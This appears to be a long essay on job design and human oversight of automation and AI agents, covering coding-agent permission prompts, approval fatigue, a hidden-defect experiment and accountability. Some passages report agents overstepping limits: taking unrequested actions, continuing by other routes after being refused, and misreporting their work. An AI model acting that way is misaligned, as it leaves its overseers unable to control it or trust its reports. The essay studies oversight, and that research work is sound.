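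The machines then stood idle for less time, especially those most prone to problems, as one would expect, since a machine that seldom stops has little downtime to save. Operators also got more satisfaction from the work itself and felt under less pressure, even though they had taken on more responsibility. Perhaps waiting beside a stopped machine for somebody else to mend it is worse than mending it. The drop in pressure doesn't directly confirm Karasek's prediction about health, because pressure isn't the same as strain, which researchers usually measure by symptoms such as anxiety.

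A later study, *Operator work design and robotics system performance* (Wall, Jackson and Davids, 1992), helps to explain the improvement. It examined a robotics line where a new payment system led operators to take more responsibility for faults. The researchers compared 101 shifts before the change with 127 after it, and found that the line's running time improved progressively.

Downtime is the number of stoppages multiplied by their average length. Operators who stop waiting for a specialist can shorten each stoppage at once, but they can't prevent stoppages until they have learned what causes them. Some invented figures show how the two effects would look:

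| | Stoppages per shift | Average length | Downtime per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 | 6 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Soon after: quicker repair | 20 | 4 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Later: prevention as well | 12 | 4 minutes | 48 minutes |

Wall and colleagues found that downtime per incident fell first, and that further gains came later, from preventing faults. If operators had only saved the time a specialist took to walk over, the improvement should have levelled off after the initial fall.

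Learning isn't the only possible explanation, because the operators' pay had changed along with their responsibilities, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other improvements to the line. But a stronger incentive would probably have had its full effect sooner. The delay fits Bainbridge's view that people learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens.

The effect is also hard to attribute to control alone, because such a change alters several features of the job at once. Wall, Corbett and colleagues, in *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, list four features of an operator's job that matter with such machinery: control, cognitive demand, responsibility for production and social interaction. Operators who take over fault-finding have more to think about as well as more to decide.

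Operators need knowledge as well as permission to act. The work psychologists Parker and Grote describe a 2001 study by Desmond Leach, Paul Jackson and Wall in which an attempt to empower operators of complex technology had failed. It succeeded after the researchers introduced feedback that increased the operators' knowledge.

### The same technology, different jobs

*Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* (Parker and Grote, 2020) extends this line of research to AI. Parker and Grote argue that technology can improve or worsen several features of a job, including autonomy, use of skills, feedback and demands, and that the result depends heavily on how people design and introduce it. They expect autonomy to change most, because people can't control a learning system well when they can't understand or predict it.

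Surgical robots, which a surgeon operates from a console away from the patient, show how far the results can differ. In one hospital, the robot at first left nurses with little to do except lay out the instruments and clean up. Then a trainee surgeon who wanted time at the console asked a senior nurse to assist beside the patient. The nurse became very good at it and pressed for others to have the same chance. Nurses ended up handling instruments inside the patient's body, a more skilled role than they had before the robot arrived, and the trainee could sit next to the surgeon and learn.

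In another study, senior surgeons used the robot to do more of the operation themselves. Trainees got the routine parts, and when they used the console, a screen magnified their every movement for their seniors to criticise. They finished training legally allowed to operate with the robot but without the skill to do so.

Two designs for the same job can give operators different feedback. On Boeing aircraft the two pilots' control columns are connected, so each pilot can see and feel what the other is doing. Airbus sidesticks don't provide this. Even a little control over software can change how people feel about it. In an experiment on forecasting, people who could modify an algorithm's forecasts trusted it more, did better and were more satisfied with the work.

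Technology meant to save time can still increase the demands on workers. Parker and Grote describe an electronic records system in Britain's National Health Service that gave staff more work because its procedures were so impractical that staff had to keep working around them.

Patterson, West and Wall (2004), in *Integrated manufacturing, empowerment, and company performance*, studied 80 manufacturers and found that those making more use of advanced technology and related production methods also tended to give shop-floor workers richer jobs. This is evidence against the idea that automation always deskills workers, but it is a correlation, and well-run companies may do more of both.

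Parker and Grote's conclusion is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. The nurses' better jobs came about almost by accident, and a hospital can't learn from a few case studies which choices would produce the same result. Parker and Grote concede that methods for designing work and technology together have had mixed success at best. The workers affected may also have little say in these choices. People with scarce skills can demand better jobs, but those with less bargaining power have to accept what the employer chooses.

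### Control over a task and control over a job

Karasek's model describes whole jobs, whereas automation usually changes particular tasks. Niehaus and colleagues argue that theories of job control therefore can't fully explain the effects of automation. For example, an insurance company's software might copy details from claim forms, which leaves a claims handler more time for difficult cases. If the same software also decides which claim to handle next and how long to spend on it, the handler has gained control over one part of the work and lost it over another. A questionnaire about the job as a whole might show no change.

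Niehaus and colleagues cite interviews at one organisation where workers lost no autonomy when technology took over repetitive tasks, and sometimes gained autonomy because they had more time for valuable work. They also analysed a 2019 German survey in which interviewers asked people how often technology gave them instructions, for example about the next step. The average answer was between "rarely" and "sometimes".

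The table gives the change in each answer, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in instruction. Niehaus and colleagues analysed information and communication technology (ICT), such as computers, separately from machines and tools.

| | Instructions from ICT | Instructions from machines |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to organise one's work | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Influence over working speed | −0.10 | −0.09 |
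| Repetition of the same steps | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Information overload | No clear link | +0.13 |
| Physical exhaustion | No clear link | +0.10 |
| Feeling drained | No clear link | +0.07 |

People who got more instructions from either machines or computers reported less control and more repetition, but only instructions from machines were associated with exhaustion. Niehaus and colleagues suggest that people who work with computers may start with enough control that losing some doesn't reduce it to a harmful level.

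All these links are small, and they don't establish what caused what. Repetitive jobs are the easiest to break into instructions, so the repetition may have come before the technology. Only about 16% of the people approached took part. But the survey suggests that employers should look at which decisions the technology makes, because "working with computers" can mean using them as tools or following their instructions.

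Researchers use the term algorithmic management for software that takes over much of a supervisor's role by setting schedules, assigning tasks and rating performance. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six member countries. Most of the American and European firms used such software, but only a minority of the Japanese ones did. Managers thought that it often improved their decisions, but some worried that they couldn't follow its logic or that it did too little to protect workers' health. The survey did not include the workers whom the software directed. Parker and Grote describe research on Uber drivers, who could choose their hours but had to accept trips without knowing the destination or the fare. Workers on one online platform had a great deal of freedom over their hours even though an algorithm assigned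 their tasks. On another platform, where pay was low, workers had to work almost continually to earn enough.

### Overseeing AI as a job

An overseer's job is not necessarily a good one, even though the overseer supervises the software rather than being managed by it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had experience grading students' work. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers that an AI system had already graded, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

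Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish, and some felt frustrated or useless. One remarked that the format had drawn them back into their old job. They did better when they looked for the cases most worth checking, such as students just below the pass mark.

Faas and colleagues used the workshops and SMART, an existing theory of work design, to derive five characteristics of good oversight work. They divide these into 12 points for a designer to consider.

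| Characteristic | What the overseer needs | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied skills and a meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline answers |
| Mastery | An understanding of the AI and of one's own role, and feedback on results | A display of how a correction changes the spread of marks |
| Autonomous | A choice of when and how to check | Tools for sorting answers or setting them aside |
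| Relational | Contact with colleagues and with the people affected | A page for sharing odd answers with other graders |
| Tolerable | A manageable load, and duties that don't overlap with the AI's | A button that asks the AI to grade again, so that the overseer doesn't have to |

Some groups deliberately left out a button for accepting each grade, because such a button encourages the overseer to grade every answer again instead of choosing where to look. One group also gave up the ability to correct grades directly, because they found themselves grading again when they had it.

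These choices don't fit well with any theory that more control is always better. The participants could largely choose how to check the answers, but that freedom was little use to them while they didn't know what the job was. In 1987 the psychologist Peter Warr proposed that control, like certain vitamins, does harm in excess as well as in deficiency. Niehaus and colleagues note that Warr's model doesn't specify the best amount. The workshops suggest that the best amount depends on how clearly the employer has defined the overseer's role.

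A sense of purpose could also distort the checking. One participant, who enjoyed the task more than others in the group did, tried to prevent AI errors from making students fail and thought that awarding too many points did no harm. An overseer with that aim may correct harsh grades and ignore generous ones, which is kind to the students who get the extra points but unfair to the rest. The 12 considerations are plausible, but the workshops didn't test whether overseers with better jobs catch more errors.

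### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Oversight may also feel different after weeks of doing it than in a workshop. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students could discuss exercises with an AI assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

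The tutors had a good deal of autonomy and found the workload manageable, but they called the task boring, tedious and tiring. One said that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference, and for most of the term the comments didn't change the system. Nobody fed them back into it until week nine, because the lecturer wanted to be sure of their quality before letting them alter an assistant that students were using.

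The tutors had job control but little control over the machine. They could decide which conversations to read and how to judge them, but their judgements had almost no effect on the assistant. Wall's operators, by contrast, cleared a fault and saw the machine start again.

An older theory of motivation helps to explain why autonomy wasn't enough. In 1975 Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that a job's power to motivate depends on five features, which workers rate:

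motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Task identity means doing a complete piece of work, and task significance means that the work matters to other people. Suppose a tutor rates the first three features at 4 out of 7, autonomy at 6 and feedback at 1, which gives a score of 4 × 6 × 1 = 24. Raising autonomy to its maximum of 7 lifts the score only to 28, but raising feedback to 4 lifts it to 96. Multiplying the ratings is a strong assumption, but the formula expresses the sensible idea that autonomy does little for people who never learn what their work achieves.

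In week nine, Faas and colleagues added five features and revised the assistant's instructions in line with the tutors' comments. They told the assistant to explain less and to give hints that revealed less of the answer.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations | Tutors could pick more interesting ones, though the work remained repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
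| An inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback | Tutors valued it but wanted comments more often |
| A way to save conversations for later | Tutors said little about it, but one used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Messages to students | Tutors could intervene more directly, but students couldn't reply |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions | Tutors saw more purpose in their work, but still doubted that their later comments would count |

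Tutors' questionnaire ratings didn't always match what they said in discussion. Ratings of mastery rose for all but one tutor after the changes. But although tutors praised the sharing page, all but one rated the task's sociability the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made them notice how little contact the task involved. Chance or tiredness could also explain much of the pattern, since there were only eight tutors, who used the new interface for three weeks as exams approached. The study also didn't measure whether the tutors became better at spotting bad answers, whereas Wall could measure downtime.

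Two problems remained that no change to the screen could fix. The tutors still couldn't trace how their comments affected the assistant's behaviour and, through it, the students. A better display can't show people the results of their work if there are none. The lecturer was reasonably cautious, since hasty changes could have harmed students. But the course team could have tested revised instructions on old conversations and shown tutors the difference, which would have given them some feedback without risk to anyone.

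The tutors also lacked a standard. One noticed that they had called something a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Others wanted guidance so that everyone would judge alike. Whether the assistant gave too much away or helped a student who was stuck depends on how the course team wants students to learn, and somebody with authority over the course has to decide that. An interface can display the standard and show tutors where they disagree about it, but if nobody has set one, whichever tutor opens the conversation has to decide.

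Some ways of making the job more rewarding could weaken the oversight or harm the people it should protect. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but tutors who learn from it what a good explanation is will find it harder to notice when it explains badly. Closer contact with students would make the work more meaningful, but tutors would know whose conversations they were reading, and students may ask an AI system questions that they would be embarrassed to ask a tutor.

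## Approving the work of AI agents

The tutors read conversations that had already ended, but a person who delegates a task to an AI agent often has to oversee it in progress, usually while doing other work. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to write a function that calculates what each member of a sports club owes. The agent draws up a plan, edits files, asks permission to run commands and returns finished code. Many of the older findings apply here, but the programmer also faces difficulties that a reactor operator doesn't.

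### Delegating the task

When a programmer gives an AI agent a task, there is often no single right answer to compare the result with. The request is a few sentences long and leaves many decisions open, such as whether a refund can push a member's balance below zero. Two programmers could decide differently and both satisfy the request. By contrast, an operator gives a reactor's controller a target temperature, and a thermometer shows whether the controller has reached it.

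Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Some put much of their effort into this stage. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test. One had learned not to leave the agent completely unsupervised, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and then, hours later, make another that conflicted with it.

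Planning of this kind should reduce the out-of-the-loop problem because it keeps the person involved in the decisions. But the developers couldn't always tell in advance how much detail an agent needed. They were also keen users, and 12 of them worked for the same company as the researchers, so less committed users may well plan less.

### Watching the agent work

The same developers rarely watched an agent in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks they delegated were small and the agent finished them quickly. When the developers looked at its log or its written reasoning, they mostly skimmed. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. If so, the agent becomes less reliable during a session just when the user, having seen it work well, is likely to be paying attention to something else, as people did in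 the 1993 complacency experiment.

Nuclear operators have to pick out meaningful changes from a noisy display. Users of AI agents also have to read text, which can arrive faster than anyone can read it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. About 42% of respondents sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of information. Reading all of it wouldn't be enough to check the work, because an agent's account of its work can differ from what it did.

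Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts figures on how oversight changes with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

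Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, and some of them probably are. When Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of interruptions, 32% seemed intended to supply missing context or corrections. But a user who has stopped approving each action can only stop the agent by interrupting it, so the interruption rate could rise even if users paid no more attention than before. The data also can't show how often people should have stepped in and didn't.

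Claude Code also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The Royal Majesty's autopilot could not do this, and a question from it might have prevented the grounding. However, stopping when uncertain does not prevent the mistakes an agent makes confidently.

### Answering permission prompts

When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, people may stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. People respond similarly to alarms that are nearly always false and to the computer security warnings they have clicked through for years.

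Part of the problem is that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A prompt to run a set-up script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). The latter paper analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Users' review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking.

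Even a clear approval prompt may not contain enough information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that what a person needs to know to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, sending a file to a colleague is harmless unless the agent copied customers' bank details into it ten steps earlier.

Refusing permission can also have less effect on an agent than on an older machine. If an operator refuses to open a valve, the valve stays shut. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on in some other way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

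Of the survey's respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Tests of behaviour suggest that people are less careful than they say. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

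The decline looks like approval fatigue, and the low prevalence effect would also lead people to miss a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor result, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They might have been more careful with their own files than in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would do them no harm. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the test can't distinguish those who missed the danger from those who were reluctant to say no.

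People can fail to block actions they didn't ask for even when the prompts are in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and every prompt described the action in everyday language. People who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those that went too far. About a third let the agent read private messages, and 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight.

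Some of those approvals were reasonable, because a traveller may be glad of a phone call that nobody requested, so the blocking rate doesn't measure attention alone. A more worrying result is that participants reported feeling highly in control whichever permission system they used. One group set rules in advance and blocked even less, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

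### Judging finished work

When the agent finishes, the programmer must decide whether to accept the code. Faulty code can have sensible names and pass its tests, so the fault may be harder to notice than an overheating reactor. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, 13 of whom named subtle bugs that get through review as a leading concern.

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood code less well when they hadn't written it. One spent a long time working out how to make a change as small as a font size. After each correction they also felt they had to read everything again, because the agent might have altered other parts. They had developed four shortcuts:

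- judging the work by the agent's plan, on the assumption that it had followed the plan
- accepting code that passed its tests
- skimming for anything that looked odd
- trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything. The shortcuts are sensible as long as the evidence doesn't repeat the agent's mistakes. But an agent that gets the refund rules wrong in the code may get them wrong again in the tests. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. This check is useful only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. The officers of the Royal Majesty also had two positions that agreed, because both came from the same instruments.

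Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the hardest shortcut to defend. One developer released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line looked right. An agent's reliability can vary widely from task to task, so its success on familiar work is weak evidence of how it will do on unfamiliar work. Users are also least able to spot mistakes in unfamiliar work.

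### An experiment with hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge an agent's finished work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom had not noticed that they weren't checking properly until something visibly went wrong. The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming six short tasks each. In each task, they had to use a coding agent to write one function and run a set of automatic checks before handing it in. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

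Each participant was given six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a defect that the checks didn't detect. In the last two, it contained a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

One task was much like the sports club's billing function. The faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

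Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each case:

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for instance by asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
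| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

Participants did more than the required minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness is a poor explanation for most of these failures. Usually, their extra checks couldn't have revealed the defect. Five people saw the evidence but misread it, much like the participants in the life-support experiment who opened the right readings but couldn't report what they showed.

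Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that a defect remained. In 79% of the unresolved cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when comparing ratings by the same person. The sixteen people who fixed only one of the two silent defects rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they fixed. People also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 where they didn't), although some of that time must have gone on the repair.

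More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's view that overseers need to understand the work itself, and Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that practice with automation doesn't eliminate complacency.

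Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that a single success undoes this effect.

That may be right, but the 9% comes from only six people, and two more repairs would have raised it to 27%. The share of participants who fixed the defect also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, although the contrast remained when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure. In the life-support experiment, people who had seen an early wrong diagnosis were still checking more after a long run of correct ones. A failed check may have a weaker effect because it also shows that the checks can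 catch mistakes, which is a reason to rely on them next time.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. They made extra checks just as often in the second half but chose them better. Between the halves, they saw the results of their first three tasks, and one participant concluded that the questions might contain a trap. Employees rarely get such prompt or complete feedback.

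Results at work could be better or worse than in the laboratory, so the 39% isn't an estimate of the share of defects that get through in a company. Four of each participant's six tasks started with faulty code, and research on rare targets suggests that people would miss a larger share if defects were less common. But the participants were aged 19 to 35, most weren't advanced programmers, and nothing depended on the code. Professionals working on software they know well might catch more.

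### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

The experiment covered a single session. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that the longer-term effect is worse, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They mean that using agents weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge of the work that a person needs to oversee them. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever reads well, a company trains its agents on those approvals, and the agents learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

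The links in this argument have very different support:

| Link | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| People pay less attention as approvals mount up | Measurement, in Anthropic's test of 1,053 people, as well as users' own reports |
| People who hand work to AI lose skill or never acquire it | Measurement for learners in short experiments; conflicting measurements for experienced doctors; self-report for critical thinking |
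| People who have lost skill catch fewer of an agent's mistakes | Mainly analogy with older automation; better programmers caught more in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, but that compares different people |
| Careless approvals train agents to seek approval | Conjecture, by analogy with research on AI systems that flatter their users |

The paper also cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. That result measures brain activity, not how well people can spot an agent's mistakes.

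The argument is weakest where it treats using an agent and overseeing it as the same activity. People lose skill because they stop doing the work. Reading an agent's code closely and predicting what it will do could count as practice, as mental rehearsal did in the research on skill decay, but a programmer who clicks "approve" all day gets no practice. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that careless oversight doesn't maintain the skills that careful oversight needs. To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to randomly assign developers to spend months either overseeing agents or writing their own code, and see which group found more planted defects.

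*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The distinction is fair, but the usage data suggest that people do adapt how they oversee agents, though nobody knows whether they adapt well.

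Another objection is that better training will make agents trustworthy enough to need little oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that agents trained on people's preferences inherit people's weaknesses, and that companies increasingly use feedback from AI instead, so human feedback can't be relied on to correct the agents. But the growing use of AI feedback also weakens their argument about a feedback loop, because a company that trains on AI feedback isn't training on the approvals of tired users.

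### The case against checking every step

Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, rather than approving every action. Only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from customers' own software appeared irreversible. When a mistake is easy to undo, correcting it afterwards can take less effort than interrupting a person a hundred times to prevent it.

Software may also be better at judging individual actions. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, against 13.6% for the testers. From the published figures it is possible to work out what the two would achieve together:

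| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Adding a person's review to the classifier raises the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. A person who clicks through every prompt adds very little to such a system, but the figures don't show how much a careful person would add.

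Evidence from real use is similar. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The classifier also makes mistakes, and in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped. Anthropic found that it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to, for example by treating a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that automatic checks are better than constant approvals, but wants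 more independent evidence because Anthropic is judging its own product. He doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from following a software package's instructions to install a second package that steals data.

The case for dropping human approval is therefore strong for routine steps that someone can undo. It is weaker for finished work, because auto mode's classifier checks for actions that are destructive or outside the user's instructions, and writing code that ignores refunds is neither. Tests can catch some of the defects that the classifier misses. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the tests captured everything the designers wanted, nobody would need to read the code. In the billing task, a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect even to someone who had never seen the code, but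 somebody would first have had to know that refunds mattered and think to test them.

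## Who answers for the outcome

If nobody thinks to test refunds and the sports club bills its members wrongly, somebody has to answer for it. The obvious candidate is the programmer who approved the code. Whether it is fair to blame them depends on what they could have known and done.

The work psychologist Gudela Grote has made this link between blame and influence central to her work on AI. In *Taming artificial intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argue that people should be accountable only for what they can control. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to somebody who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. To have control, a person needs to be able to see what the system is doing (transparency), foresee what it will do next (predictability) and change it (influence).

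Accountability gives people a reason to use their control well, but it doesn't give them control they lack. Grote and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have examined people who answer for things they can't control. The studies they cite suggest that accountability is less stressful for people with more autonomy at work, and that it reduces biases in decisions only when people understand those biases. So warning overseers that they will answer for every error probably won't help much if they don't know how the system goes wrong.

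The opposite mismatch, control without accountability, often occurs alongside the first, because a person who controls a system can pass the blame to someone who doesn't. To prevent this, Grote and colleagues would assign accountability according to who can still understand the system. Users should answer for the results of a system they can understand and correct. If it is too complex for them, its developers should answer, since they can still limit it, for example by stopping it from learning once it is accurate enough. If even the developers can't predict what it will do, senior managers should answer. That seems right, because they can still decide not to use it.

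The proposal is weaker on how to achieve its aim. Grote and colleagues want developers, users and managers to negotiate who controls what and who answers for what, and they expect everyone to be worse off if each party acts purely out of self-interest. But a manager who can shift the blame to a clerk may benefit from acting that way.

### Fifteen seconds for each decision

Suppose an AI system reviews welfare payments, and a benefits officer has to approve each decision to stop one. The officer's quota is 1,800 decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves 15 seconds for each, but reading a claimant's file takes five minutes. The office penalises officers who fall behind and requires them to explain in writing every rejection of a decision. The system is wrong in 2% of cases, so the officer receives 36 wrong decisions a day.

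An officer who ignored the quota and read files all day would finish 90, or 5%. If the officer picked them at random, they would contain on average fewer than two of the 36 errors. The manager who set the quota has more influence over how many errors are missed than the officer does, however conscientious the officer is.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that an overseer has to meet to reduce risk effectively. The officer clearly fails one of them and is in doubtful shape on two more:

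| Condition | What it requires | The benefits officer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does or what follows from it | Met for a single case, since a rejection keeps the payment going, but the officer can't suspend the system |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the remedy | Not met, because the relevant facts are in a file the officer has no time to read |
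| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out | Doubtful after hundreds of similar decisions |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk | Doubtful, because the office penalises the officer for taking time |

The officer keeps self-control despite the penalty for delay, because slowing down is still a real option, though an unattractive one. Sterz and colleagues distinguish such options from those that only seem to exist, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The penalty affects the officer's intentions by setting a wish to protect claimants against a wish to keep the job. Faas and colleagues suggest that more satisfying oversight work would make fitting intentions more likely, but the officer would still be under pressure from the quota.

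The written explanations may also do harm. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must justify each override may let a doubtful decision stand when they can't think of a good explanation. In the benefits office only rejections need a justification, so approval is easier even when the officer suspects an error.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. By that standard, the officer is responsible for approving a decision that was obviously wrong from what the screen showed, but not for errors that only the file would reveal. An officer who approved obviously wrong decisions out of spite would be fully responsible but ineffective as an overseer, so effective oversight also requires the fourth condition.

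The conditions come from a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough. Some evidence suggests that people judge their own responsibility in a similar way. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than overseers who had a choice. If an employer reduces approval to a formality, the people who sign may therefore not feel the responsibility that the employer hoped a signature would create.

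### A step in the process or a check on it

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, decide who counts as an overseer by distinguishing between approving a system's actions and watching them. A "gate" is a person whose approval the system needs, which makes them part of the process that produces the decision. A "switch" is a person outside that process who can stop or correct it but is not needed for it to run. In their view, only a switch is in a position to oversee the process, and then only if prepared for the role and able to intervene.

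On this account, the benefits officer is part of a process that somebody else ought to oversee. A team leader who compared a sample of decisions with the files every week, and could suspend the system, would come much closer to being an overseer. The team leader's checks would include the officer's approvals.

This is partly a matter of definition. A judge who has to sign every order and reads each one carefully surely protects people from bad recommendations, whatever the role is called. Baum and Laux accept that one person can be both gate and switch, like a programmer who approves an agent's commands and also monitors its work. But they argue that the two roles conflict, because someone who helped to produce a decision is less detached when judging it. If one person has to do both, they recommend that other people review patterns across many decisions and check that the organisation is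 following its rules.

A person outside the process isn't necessarily independent either. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and gradually learns to recognise danger from the system's predictions. The clinician can override any alert, but may have come to miss the same dangers the system misses. The tutors who learned from their AI assistant what a good explanation looks like ran a similar risk.

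The distinction also matters in law. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The benefits office could argue that its decisions aren't solely automated because an officer clicks "approve" on each one, but European regulators have warned that purely nominal involvement doesn't count. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so adding a person later won't always take a system outside the rule. Even so, Baum and Laux think the wording of Article 22 leads people to ask whether a person was present, when it would be more useful to ask whether that person could have changed anything.

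### Who takes the blame

After an accident, people tend to look first at whoever was operating the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Uber's software didn't recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo whose own safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but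 didn't rule out charges against Vasquez.

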